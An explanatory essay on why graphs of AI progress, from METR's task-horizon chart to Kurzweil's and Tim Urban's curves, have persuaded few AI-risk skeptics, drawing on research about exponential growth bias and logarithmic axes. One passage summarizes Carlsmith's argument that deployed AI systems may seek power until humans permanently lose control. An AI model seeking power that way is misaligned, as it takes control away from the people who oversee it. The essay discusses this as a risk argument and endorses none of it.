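# Why graphs of AI progress have had mixed results in persuading skeptics of AI risk

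## What a graph of AI progress is meant to prove

A capability trend graph plots a measure of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do against time, usually with a fitted line for readers to extend into the future. People who worry about advanced AI often use such graphs as evidence. The best known is currently from METR, a research non-profit. It shows the length of software tasks that AI systems complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. A research talk, *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, describes that chart as "very load bearing" in how many people think about the pace of AI and its risks.

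*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt has compared METR's chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Steinhardt thinks the chart could guide strategy on AI risk as the Keeling Curve guided climate strategy. Nguyen and Fithian also credit the chart with helping to prompt the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, US Senator Bernie Sanders and others to advocate a slowdown in AI development.

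The results have been more mixed with skeptics. Here, a skeptic of AI risk means someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whether or not they expect it to become very capable. So a person can accept every data point on a graph of AI progress, and the trend line through them, and still be a skeptic.

### The argument in four steps

A rising curve is not yet an argument about danger. Somebody has to add premises, and they usually go unstated. Written out, the argument runs roughly like this:

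1. The graph measures something that matters.
2. The growth will continue, at least for some years.
3. AI systems at the projected level would be dangerous.
4. So people have reason to worry, or to act, now.

Anyone who argues from the graph has to assume that its vertical axis tracks the ability they care about, because the data points cannot establish this. The graph does support the claim that growth will continue, since a regular trend over several years is evidence, though not proof, about the next few. It provides no evidence about danger. The axis may be in hours, points, or percentages, none of which measures harm, and the line would look the same whether the systems were easy or impossible to control. The case for acting now also requires the premise that early action does some good.

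The danger step hides a lot of argument. One of the fullest attempts to write it down is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the ones before:

- It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and that understand what holding power would do for them.
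- There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
- Some deployed systems will seek power in high-impact ways.
- This will scale up until humanity has permanently lost control.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

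Only the opening premise is about what AI can do, and a capability graph can provide evidence for only part of it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument into similar parts, including whether AI systems will know that they are AI systems, whether their goals will diverge from human ones and whether they will seek power to achieve those goals. Evidence on these questions has to come from sources other than benchmark trends.

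There is also some doubt about what "the projected level" would mean. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) calls it "fraught" to speculate about the effects of AI systems that can do tasks of months or years. If the trend reaches three years, an AI might be able to stand in for a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole project unsupervised. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a human, so the measure can't be used to tell which. This makes the step from the projected level to danger hard to state precisely, and even harder to infer from a graph.

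### Exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

Most of the force of these graphs comes from exponential growth. A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant factor, rather than a constant amount, in each equal period, and its doubling time is the period in which it doubles. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that this surprises people because growth seems slow at first, yet each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

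If a measure has just doubled from half an hour to one hour in seven months, those two data points fit many possible futures. The measure might keep adding half an hour every seven months, keep doubling every seven months, or start doubling every four months.

| Months from now | Adds half an hour every 7 months | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
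| 12 | 1.9 hours | 3.3 hours | 8 hours |
| 24 | 2.7 hours | 11 hours | 64 hours |
| 36 | 3.6 hours | 35 hours | 512 hours |

After two years, the three forecasts are about 2.7 hours, about 11 hours and 64 hours. After three years, the last is roughly three months of full-time work, while the first is still less than a morning's work. People often expect steady additions, and anyone who does will think the other two forecasts absurd. Psychologists call this tendency to underestimate exponential growth "exponential growth bias".

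On an ordinary axis, an exponential curve looks flat and then shoots upward, which makes the early years unreadable. Chart-makers therefore often use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances mark equal ratios. The step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 32 to 64, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. The newsletter Understanding AI reminds its readers of this when it discusses METR's chart. A straight line looks like modest, steady progress to anyone who misses the axis labels.

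The logarithmic scale also explains why defenders of these charts worry little about errors in single points. If every true value were half of what the chart gives, the line would be lower but have the same slope. Each milestone would arrive one doubling time later, so a seven-month doubling time would mean a seven-month delay. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises policymakers to watch the slope more than the current position. An error in the slope matters more, as the last two columns of the table show.

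Growth can also be faster than exponential. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity rises. This could in principle happen if AI systems began to improve AI systems. On a logarithmic chart, hyperbolic growth would appear as a line bending upward, whereas many skeptics expect the line to bend downward.

### Which step the skeptic rejects

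Earlier writers have sorted doubters by attitude. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), for example, separates "denialists", who hold that the benefits of AI far outweigh any risk, from "skeptics", who recognize some potential for harm but stay critical. Sorting doubters by which step of the argument they reject is more useful for predicting how they will respond to a graph, because two critics with the same attitude may reject quite different steps.

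Some critics reject the measure itself. In *Against the METR graph*, published in the AI publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's benchmark provides "almost nothing" to go on in judging whether AI will bring mass automation, existential danger or a utopia. He says the tasks are contrived and the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative group of engineers. He also argues that if the times for long tasks are more inflated than those for short ones, correcting them would make the line less steep as well as lower.

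In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to social media posts that apply the graph's findings on software tasks to tasks in general, which the researchers behind the graph did not do. In slides published by the World Bank, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly points out that AI has passed the bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions all day.

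These critics have a point about how people use the charts. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* infers from a seven-month doubling in task length that AI becomes "over three times more capable each year", which would make it about 5,000 times more capable than the 2023 model GPT-4 by 2030. It does add that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks. But METR warns that doubling the time horizon, its name for this task length, does not double the degree of automation, and it is not clear what 5,000 times more capable would mean. In a sympathetic statistical analysis, Nguyen and Fithian list five questions about whether such a measure captures capability, beginning with whether the tasks represent real ones, but they assume favorable answers to three so that they can test the other two.

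Others accept the measure but doubt that the trend will continue. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that extrapolating a past trend cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Skeptics usually worry that the trend is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs almost exponentially, passes an inflection point and levels off. Nobody can reliably tell a sigmoid from an exponential using only the early part of the curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's data and found that the inflection point had already passed. Its stated aim is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of its own.

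*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, says that on the day the paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that kept to the exponential trend. It calls the episode a case of "exponential blindness". Most later evidence also suggests that progress has not slowed. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, and Nguyen and Fithian, with data running to May 2026, do not challenge the exponential growth they observe. So the claim that the curve has already bent looks weak, but no graph of past progress could rule out a later bend.

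The most interesting skeptics to try to persuade accept that progress is rapid but reject the danger. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor are the clearest example. In a guide to their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a long causal chain separates capability from social impact, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They expect impacts to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and keeping AI under control does not seem particularly hard to them. They therefore say that a disappointing model should not make people more sympathetic to their view, nor a breakthrough less, which matters to anyone arguing from a graph. They decline the label "AI skeptics" because they compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects, but their views on catastrophe fit the definition used here.

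People can belong to this group for several reasons. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad names each of Carlsmith's premises, such as Alignment Difficulty or Disempowerment, and observes that critics can dispute many of them. A capability graph addresses very few of these possible objections.

Finally, some people object to acting now, whatever they think of the rest. A review in the online journal Jotwell takes Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay to imply that even if superintelligence does bring existential risks one day, preparations made today will prove misdirected. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs two related arguments from the popular press. One is that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already does, and the other is that there will be checkpoints along the way at which people can still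 intervene. A steep curve might weaken the checkpoint argument somewhat, because it leaves less time between checkpoints, but it has no bearing on the argument about distraction.

### Why a convincing graph may barely move the total

The probabilities of the steps multiply, so convincing a skeptic of one step can have only a limited effect on their overall estimate. Suppose a skeptic gives 50% to very capable AI arriving in the coming decades and 1% to catastrophe if it arrives. Their overall probability of catastrophe by this route is 0.5%. If a graph convinces them almost completely that such AI is coming, raising the 50% to 95%, the total rises only to 0.95%. An argument that instead raised the 1% to 10% would bring the total to 5%.

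A second imaginary skeptic gives very capable AI a 5% chance of arriving and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1%. If the same graph raises the 5% to 95%, this person's total rises to 19%. The two skeptics started with similar totals, but only the second had a low total because they doubted that very capable AI would arrive. Capability graphs are most likely to persuade people with that doubt.

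Carlsmith's estimate is closer to the first case. He put the overall probability at about 5% in 2021 and revised it to above 10% in 2022. According to a summary from Imperial College London, he reached the original estimate by multiplying the probabilities he gave to six premises, including 65% for the one about timelines. If a graph had made him certain of that premise and changed nothing else, his estimate would have risen from 5% to about 8%.

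"Changed nothing else" is an assumption that a worried reader may well reject. If safety depends on having enough time to learn how to control these systems, a steeper curve should raise both the probability that they arrive and the probability of catastrophe if they do. That argument seems right, but it will persuade only someone who already thinks control is difficult. A skeptic whose 1% estimate rests on the belief that control is fairly easy may see no reason to revise it when the doubling time falls from seven months to four.

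### Five things a study might measure

Asking whether a graph persuaded people is therefore too coarse. A study might measure whether they understand the graph, for instance whether they can read a logarithmic axis and say what the line implies. It might also measure their forecasts of what AI will do and when, how worried they feel, what probability they give to catastrophe, or which policies they support. Polls already measure some of these separately. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports separate results for support for a pause on some AI research, views on regulation, and the expectation of human extinction. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* likewise separates concern about the pace of AI, concern about catastrophe, and support for bans.

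A message can make people more concerned about AI without changing which policies they support. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to a message that placed job losses from "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060. They report in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) that the messages, taken together, raised concern about technological unemployment but did not shift support for policies such as job retraining or a universal basic income. Bringing the date closer generally made no difference to either. The messages gave dates rather than graphs and were about jobs, so the result does not transfer directly to graphs about catastrophic risk. But it does show that whether a message appears to have worked can depend on whether researchers measure concern or policy support.

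People can also agree on policy without agreeing on risk. AI 2027 is a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject outright the inference from AI progress to danger, wrote that they were preparing a joint statement with the AI 2027 team on where they agree. They consider agreeing on policy more important than sharing beliefs.

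## Ray Kurzweil's charts and the claim that people think in straight lines

People used rising curves to argue about AI long before there were AI benchmarks to plot. The best-known early charts come from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on reading machines and speech recognition and joined Google in 2012. He charted computing hardware and the history of life and technology, and concluded from these trends that by about 2045 progress would be so fast that it would transform human life irreversibly. He calls this the Singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, notes that Kurzweil treats his "law of accelerating returns" as proof that the Singularity is inevitable.

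### Computing power per dollar

The main chart in Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) covers 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The horizontal axis is the year, and the logarithmic vertical axis is the number of instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. Kurzweil preferred this measure to the number of transistors on a chip because it captures improvements in computer design. It also let him extend the trend back to mechanical calculators, which predate chips by decades.

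The line on Kurzweil's logarithmic chart bent upward, whereas steady exponential growth would have made it straight. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

He explained this with a simple feedback model in which computing power is proportional to *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and computers help people add to that knowledge. *W* then grows at a rate proportional to itself, d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate *k* grows exponentially too, instead of staying constant.

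The roboticist Hans Moravec had charted computing hardware before Kurzweil, and the 2005 version of Kurzweil's chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, cites Moravec's data and his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The economist William Nordhaus also drew heavily on Moravec's data. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, Nordhaus found that performance had improved by an average of 55% a year since 1940, but by less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% a year after 1980. These figures support the long exponential trend, but not the smooth acceleration Kurzweil saw in it.

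To relate hardware to intelligence, Kurzweil estimated the computing power of a brain by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049. He wasn't very worried about errors in the estimate, because being off by a factor of 100 would move the date by only about six years.

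Piekniewski (2024), in *Singularity missed*, accepts the hardware trend but objects to this kind of reassurance. He questions how anyone can equate computing speed with a brain. If calculations per second are the wrong unit for what brains do, moving the brain label a few years along the curve doesn't help.

### Life, the wheel and the World Wide Web on one line

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) extends the argument from computers to the whole history of life and technology. Its chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots major events, including the Cambrian explosion, the invention of writing and the industrial revolution. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. The gaps shrink from two billion years between the origin of life and complex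 cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

An obvious objection is that Kurzweil chose the events himself, knowing what he wanted to show. In response, he combined fifteen lists of key events from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The trend line became thicker but was still there. The physicist Theodore Modis had grouped the events on these lists into 28 clusters, which showed the same pattern.

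This is a fair answer to the charge of personal cherry-picking, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the lists may share. People know more about the recent past and divide it more finely. Suppose someone lists one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which make a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. Someone with the same habit writing in the year 1000 would have produced the same line, but with the acceleration leading up to their own time. So readers can't tell from the chart whether the acceleration is real or reflects the perspective of people who all wrote their lists at about the same time. Modis himself did not accept Kurzweil's conclusion, and has argued that this kind of growth levels off.

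### Why Kurzweil thought people disagreed with him

Kurzweil argued that doubters were unconvinced because they held an "intuitive linear" view of progress, in which change continues at today's rate. He recommended a "historical exponential" view, in which the rate keeps rising. He pointed out that any short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so recent experience misleads even experts. In remarks published by the Computer History Museum (2013), he added that linear prediction is "hard-wired in our brains" because our ancestors had to predict where a moving animal would be, and extending its path in a straight line worked well. He told the Academy of Achievement that people readily agree that technical change is accelerating, but "don't really incorporate that".

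Experiments show that people underestimate exponential growth, but Kurzweil mostly relied on anecdotes. The best one, from his 2005 book, is about the human genome. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, so finishing within fifteen years seemed absurd to many of them. But if the amount transcribed doubles every year, the job takes about fourteen years, and the project did finish on time.

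Another of Kurzweil's anecdotes shows that people who understand exponential growth can still misjudge which things are growing exponentially. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, said that in fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil thought this was shortsighted and expected such drugs within five to ten years, but none had arrived by 2015.

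### Tim Urban's stick figure

Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015) took the argument to a much wider audience. Urban, who writes and illustrates the blog Wait But Why, opens the essay with a hand-drawn graph of human progress against time. The line is nearly flat for most of its length, and a stick figure stands on it just before it shoots upward. He then redraws the graph as the figure would see it, showing only the flat past. Futurist Gerd's *Must-read piece by Tim Urban (WaitButWhy)* (2015) reposted the drawings and said they "really nail" the challenges of living in an exponential world.

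The drawing has no numbers or data. To accept it, a reader has to believe that human progress is a single quantity, that this quantity grows exponentially, and that we are alive just before the bend. The last belief is the strangest, because an exponential curve only seems to bend, and where it seems to bend depends on where the chart ends. If someone plots ten doublings on an ordinary axis, the line stays in the bottom eighth of the chart for the first seven and climbs the rest of the way in the last three. The next ten doublings make the same picture with bigger numbers on the axis.

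Kurzweil's book has a similar diagram. He labels the bend the "knee of the curve" and wrote that technology was just reaching it. The writer Kevin Kelly called his critique of the book "The Singularity Is Always Near". In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil explained that by "singularity" he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult to see past, rather than a point where growth becomes infinite. That is a reasonable use of the metaphor, but people at every date have found the future difficult to see.

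Urban also tells readers why they will resist. In the text that Gizmodo Australia reprinted, he imagines them thinking "nahhhhhhh" and gives three reasons: they think in straight lines, recent history can mislead them, and personal experience makes them stubborn. On the second, he says that 2008 to 2015 had been less groundbreaking than the years before, but that a huge growth spurt might be brewing. It is hard to see what recent evidence could have counted against him, since fast progress would confirm the curve and slow progress would be a lull before the next spurt.

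Still, this was a good guess about AI. Urban describes it as "spectacularly difficult" to build a computer that can tell a dog from a cat, which ordinary AI systems now do easily. Readers who doubted in 2015 that AI would improve quickly were wrong, even if the drawing gave them little reason to change their minds.

The essay was popular. Ryan reported in *The AI Revolution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the first part had been shared 22,000 times by the day the second came out, and expected the essay to become the standard popular introduction to AI risk. Guan (2015) called it a "perfect primer for the layperson" in *Wait But Why*, a post for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. Both writers already took the subject seriously, so their recommendations are little evidence of what skeptics thought of the essay.

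Exponential graphs have also put some people off. In the LessWrong discussion *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, one reader remembers dismissing the Singularity after finding a Wikipedia article full of Kurzweil quotations and exponential graphs, though the reader still thought AI was achievable and would have profound effects. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson read Kurzweil's whole book and responded with *The Singularity Is Far*. He grants that people might build superintelligent AI within a century but thinks this is less likely than enthusiasts suppose.

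### Why nobody can see the top of an S-curve from the bottom

Exponential growth usually runs out of something. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply exponentially until food and space run short, and then their numbers level off. In the standard formula for an S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate at any moment is

*r* × (1 − *x*/*K*)

where *x* is the current level, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the growth rate when the ceiling is far away. When *x* is 1% of *K*, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling at all, and ordinary measurement error can easily hide a difference that small.

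Here are three quantities that all start at 1 and double about once a year at first:

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 24,681 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 91,294 | 999 |

With five years of data, nobody could tell these curves apart. After ten years the lower ceiling is obvious, but the higher one is still practically invisible. A more sophisticated curve doesn't help, because the early data contain almost no information about the ceiling, *K*. Skeptics and enthusiasts both face this problem. A 2005 review of Kurzweil at Econlib asks how anyone could tell that far faster growth was coming until it had almost arrived.

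Kurzweil accepted that every individual technology follows an S-curve. In the 2001 essay he predicted that Moore's law, the regular shrinking of transistors, would end by 2019. But he argued that when one technology levels off, another takes over. Chips were the fifth in a series that began with electromechanical calculators and ran through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. This is a better reply than simply extending the line, since his chart shows growth continuing through four changes of technology, but the forecast still depends on a new technology arriving each time.

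Growth could also slow because each improvement is harder than the last. In an argument Gwern discusses, the writer Ramez Naam says that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only about 70% as intelligent as itself. Whether difficulty rises that way is an open question that a chart of past hardware can't settle.

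### Paul Allen's objection about software

In *The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that faster hardware would not be enough. The blog alfin2200 (2011) quotes their central claim that sufficiently advanced software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". They expected this understanding to come slowly because of a "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the brain's structure gets harder to understand as researchers learn more about it. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists two other routes in their argument, duplicating a brain or creating an equivalent from scratch.

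Allen had made his fortune in an industry built on ever-cheaper computing, so he almost certainly understood exponential growth. He and Greaves doubted that the quantity on Kurzweil's chart was the one that mattered.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book and cited only the 2001 essay. But even in that essay, Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and explained how the software could be developed. He expected brain scanning to improve exponentially, so that engineers could copy the brain's design. He also thought the design was simpler than it looked, because the human genome holds only about a billion bytes, or about 100 million without the repetition.

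Neither side predicted the route very well. Engineers built today's leading AI systems by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, not from a scientific theory of cognition or scanned brains. This training took enormous computing power, so hardware mattered more than Allen and Greaves allowed. Kurzweil had at least mentioned training neural networks as one possibility, although he called reverse engineering the brain "the most compelling scenario".

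### The same curve as good news

Kurzweil mainly used his charts to promise benefits. In the 2005 book he says that the Singularity will let people live as long as they want and overcome age-old problems. In the 2001 essay he predicts that superhuman intelligences will appear to biological humans as "their transcendent servants". The book also discusses dangers. It has a chapter on promise and peril, with a section on protection from "unfriendly" AI, and it warns that the Singularity will amplify our ability to act on destructive inclinations. But a reader could accept every chart and still feel optimistic about AI.

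Event organizers often paired Kurzweil, as the optimist, with Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, as the pessimist. When a Nobel laureate dismissed Joy's worries about self-replicating nanotechnology, saying it was a hundred years away, Kurzweil took Joy's side. He said that at an accelerating rate, a hundred years of progress would take twenty-five. Although the two men agreed about the pace of progress, Kurzweil opposed Joy's proposal that humanity give up some dangerous technologies.

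Urban also kept the two questions apart. In the second part of his Wait But Why essay, he asks first when superintelligence will arrive and then whether it will be good for us. The exponential argument bears on the first question. For the second, he uses other material, including a 2013 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which AI experts gave, on average, a 52% chance that human-level AI would turn out well or extremely well and a 31% chance that it would turn out badly or extremely badly. He places Kurzweil among the optimists in "Confident Corner" and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, on "Anxious Avenue".

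## Experiments on exponential growth and the Covid-19 charts

Kurzweil and Urban both told their readers that people naturally think linearly. Psychologists have tested a version of this claim since the 1970s, and in 2020 they tested it on the spread of Covid-19, which mattered to everyone taking part. Their experiments show fairly well when people misjudge exponential growth, but they provide much weaker evidence that seeing a chart changes what people want done.

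### The pollution index

In what seems to be the first published experiment on how people estimate exponential growth, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) showed people five yearly values of a pollution index, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for an intuitive estimate of the value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the previous one, so the answer is about 22,000 if the pattern holds. According to the legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

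*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) describes a simple model that fits people's extrapolations of exponential growth. If the true series multiplies by *e*<sup>*b*</sup> each year, people answer as though it multiplied by α*e*<sup>β*b*</sup>. An accurate forecaster would have α and β both equal to 1. The participants' α was 1 or slightly more, but their β was typically below 0.2.

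For the pollution index, *b* is 1 and the true multiplier is about 2.7. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the multiplier drops to about 1.2, and the forecast after five years is about 400 instead of 22,000. Wagenaar and Timmers concluded that people do multiply, but by far too small a number. "Thinking in straight lines" is therefore not quite the right description, and in this case it understates the error, since adding the last year's increase of 93 five more times would give 613.

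Giving people more data did not help. Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students series that covered the same range with three, five or seven numbers. The students who saw three numbers made forecasts about three times as high as those who saw seven. They thought this was probably because people judge growth from the first few differences in a series, which shrink as extra points fill the gaps. If the same is true of AI charts, adding more models strengthens the evidence for the trend but doesn't make readers expect more growth.

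People forecast exponential series much better when the numbers fall. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) compares the pollution series with one that falls from 22,026 to 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403. After five more years, the rising series reaches 22,026 and the falling one reaches 3. Both series change by the same factor each year, but many readers will find the forecast of 22,026 much harder to believe. An AI chart might therefore be easier to extend if it plotted the falling cost of a fixed task rather than the rising length of tasks.

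Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, treats the 1975 experiment as flawed research that scientists cited more often once the pandemic began. But the case for exponential growth bias no longer depends on that experiment, because later researchers also found large underestimates using quite different tasks.

### Growth rates and doubling times

*Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) reports one of the clearest later experiments. Schonger and Sele ran it online with 227 university students on 25 and 26 March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19 in Switzerland. They excluded students of mathematics, science and engineering, so the most common fields were law, medicine and architecture.

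The students read about a country with 974 infections and estimated, without a calculator, how many there would be in 30 days. One group read that infections grow by 26% per day, and the other that they double every three days. These describe the same growth, because 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is almost exactly 2. Each student also answered a slower version, with growth of 9% per day or a doubling every eight days. In a third question, the students estimated how many infections the country would avoid if hand-washing and social distancing slowed the spread from the faster rate to the slower one.

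| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, growth-rate wording | Median answer, doubling-time wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 (90% too low) | 256,000 (67% too low) |
| Slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65% too low) | 15,000 (41% too low) |
| Infections avoided | about 985,000 | 8,600 (94% too low) | 82,000 (87% too low) |

The percentages show how many students gave answers that were too low. With fast growth, the median student who read the growth rate was wrong by a factor of more than sixty. The error looks less absurd when measured in time. Infections in this imaginary country would pass that student's answer of 15,000 on about day 12, so the student was 18 days behind. The median student who read the doubling time was about six days behind, as if they had counted eight doublings instead of ten.

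Stating growth as a doubling time presumably helps because most people can double a number a few times in their heads but can't compound 26% thirty times. People who argue from AI charts usually give a doubling time already, but they can't expect it to remove the bias entirely. In the Swiss experiment, the median student guessed slightly too high for growth of just under four doublings, but guessed only a quarter of the correct figure for ten. Over three years, a seven-month doubling time gives about five doublings, and a four-month doubling time gives nine. If adults judge software tasks as these students judged infections, many will estimate the slower AI trend fairly well but guess far too low on the faster one.

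The question about avoided infections is closer to what readers face when analysts announce that the doubling time has fallen, because it asked participants to compare two exponential curves. Almost everyone underestimated the difference, and not only because they underestimated each curve. In the original analysis of these data, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele looked at students who got this question first. About two-thirds of those who read growth rates, and three-quarters of those who read doubling times, gave a number smaller than the difference between their own two forecasts. So people may accept that AI abilities double every few months and still badly underestimate how much a drop in the doubling time from seven months to four would matter. However, the experiment asked about slowing growth, so it doesn't show whether people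 misjudge a speed-up to the same degree.

Knowing about the bias didn't protect the students. After the main questions, Schonger and Sele asked the students how they thought most other participants had answered. In the two groups, 83% and 91% said that most answers would be too low. They may have worked this out while struggling with the questions, but some must have known it beforehand, since newspapers were full of warnings about exponential growth that month. Schonger and Sele compare the bias to an optical illusion, which people still see after they know it is one. *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, which describes an experiment with incentives for participants, also reports that people strongly overestimate the accuracy of their intuitive answers. People apparently find it easier to believe that others underestimate exponential growth than to correct their own guesses, which is a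 problem for essays that begin by telling readers about the bias.

### Reading an axis and extending a line

A logarithmic axis should help people extend exponential trends, because it turns the curve into a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people on scatterplots and found that they extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. But on a logarithmic axis, readers also have to convert a position back into a number, which is difficult.

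In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues separated these two skills. They showed 95 students in Vilnius a chart of made-up daily Covid-19 case counts for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic. Half the students studied foreign languages and half computer science. Some saw the chart with a linear axis and others with a logarithmic one, and all answered the same questions.

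| Task | Correct with linear axis | Correct with logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read Spain's cases on day 6 | 86% | 42% |
| Say when Spain's cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country's path Czech cases would follow | 60% | 96% |

Most mistakes on the logarithmic chart came from reading it as if the axis were linear. Spain's value on day 6 lay halfway between the lines for 100 and 1,000. On a logarithmic axis, the halfway point is the number with the same ratio to both ends, here about 316, so 300 was the best answer available. Many students chose 500. About half also thought that two rises of equal height on the chart meant equal increases in cases, when the later increase was far larger.

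Students had trouble predicting future cases from the linear axis. Czech cases were following Spain's path a few days late, but on this axis they looked more like Finland's small outbreak, and 40% of students expected them to stay small. Students with the linear axis also underestimated the number of Czech cases on day 10. The correct answer was 640, but the language students guessed 282 on average and the computer science students 414. Students with the logarithmic axis guessed too high. They could see the line's direction, but seem to have read its height as if the axis were linear.

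*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) also found that a logarithmic axis helps with prediction. Its 122 volunteers saw the first 20 days of an invented outbreak and predicted the number of cases on day 30. Forecasts were worst on a linear axis that ran up to 10,000, far above anything in the data. This can happen on real charts when a country with a new outbreak is shown alongside one where the virus arrived earlier. On a logarithmic axis, the range made no difference. Forecasts on that axis were about right when cases grew by an average of 31% a day, but at the fastest rates they were mostly no better than forecasts on a linear axis fitted to the data.

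This matters for any AI chart that leaves room for future progress. If a linear axis runs up to a month of work because the chart-maker expects AI to get there, today's systems sit near the bottom and the growth so far is hard to see.

*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with real data that seems to contradict all this. About 2,000 Americans saw the total number of US Covid-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020 on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. As in Vilnius, the logarithmic axis made the past harder to read. When asked which of two weeks had seen the larger rise in deaths, 84% were right with the linear axis and 41% with the logarithmic one. For an invented disease, where news reports could not help them, the figures were 92% and 10%. But the linear axis also led to better predictions.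 When asked to predict the number of deaths a week later, 41% of the linear group and 30% of the logarithmic group gave an answer within the 95% range of a standard statistical forecast, and the logarithmic group tended to guess too high.

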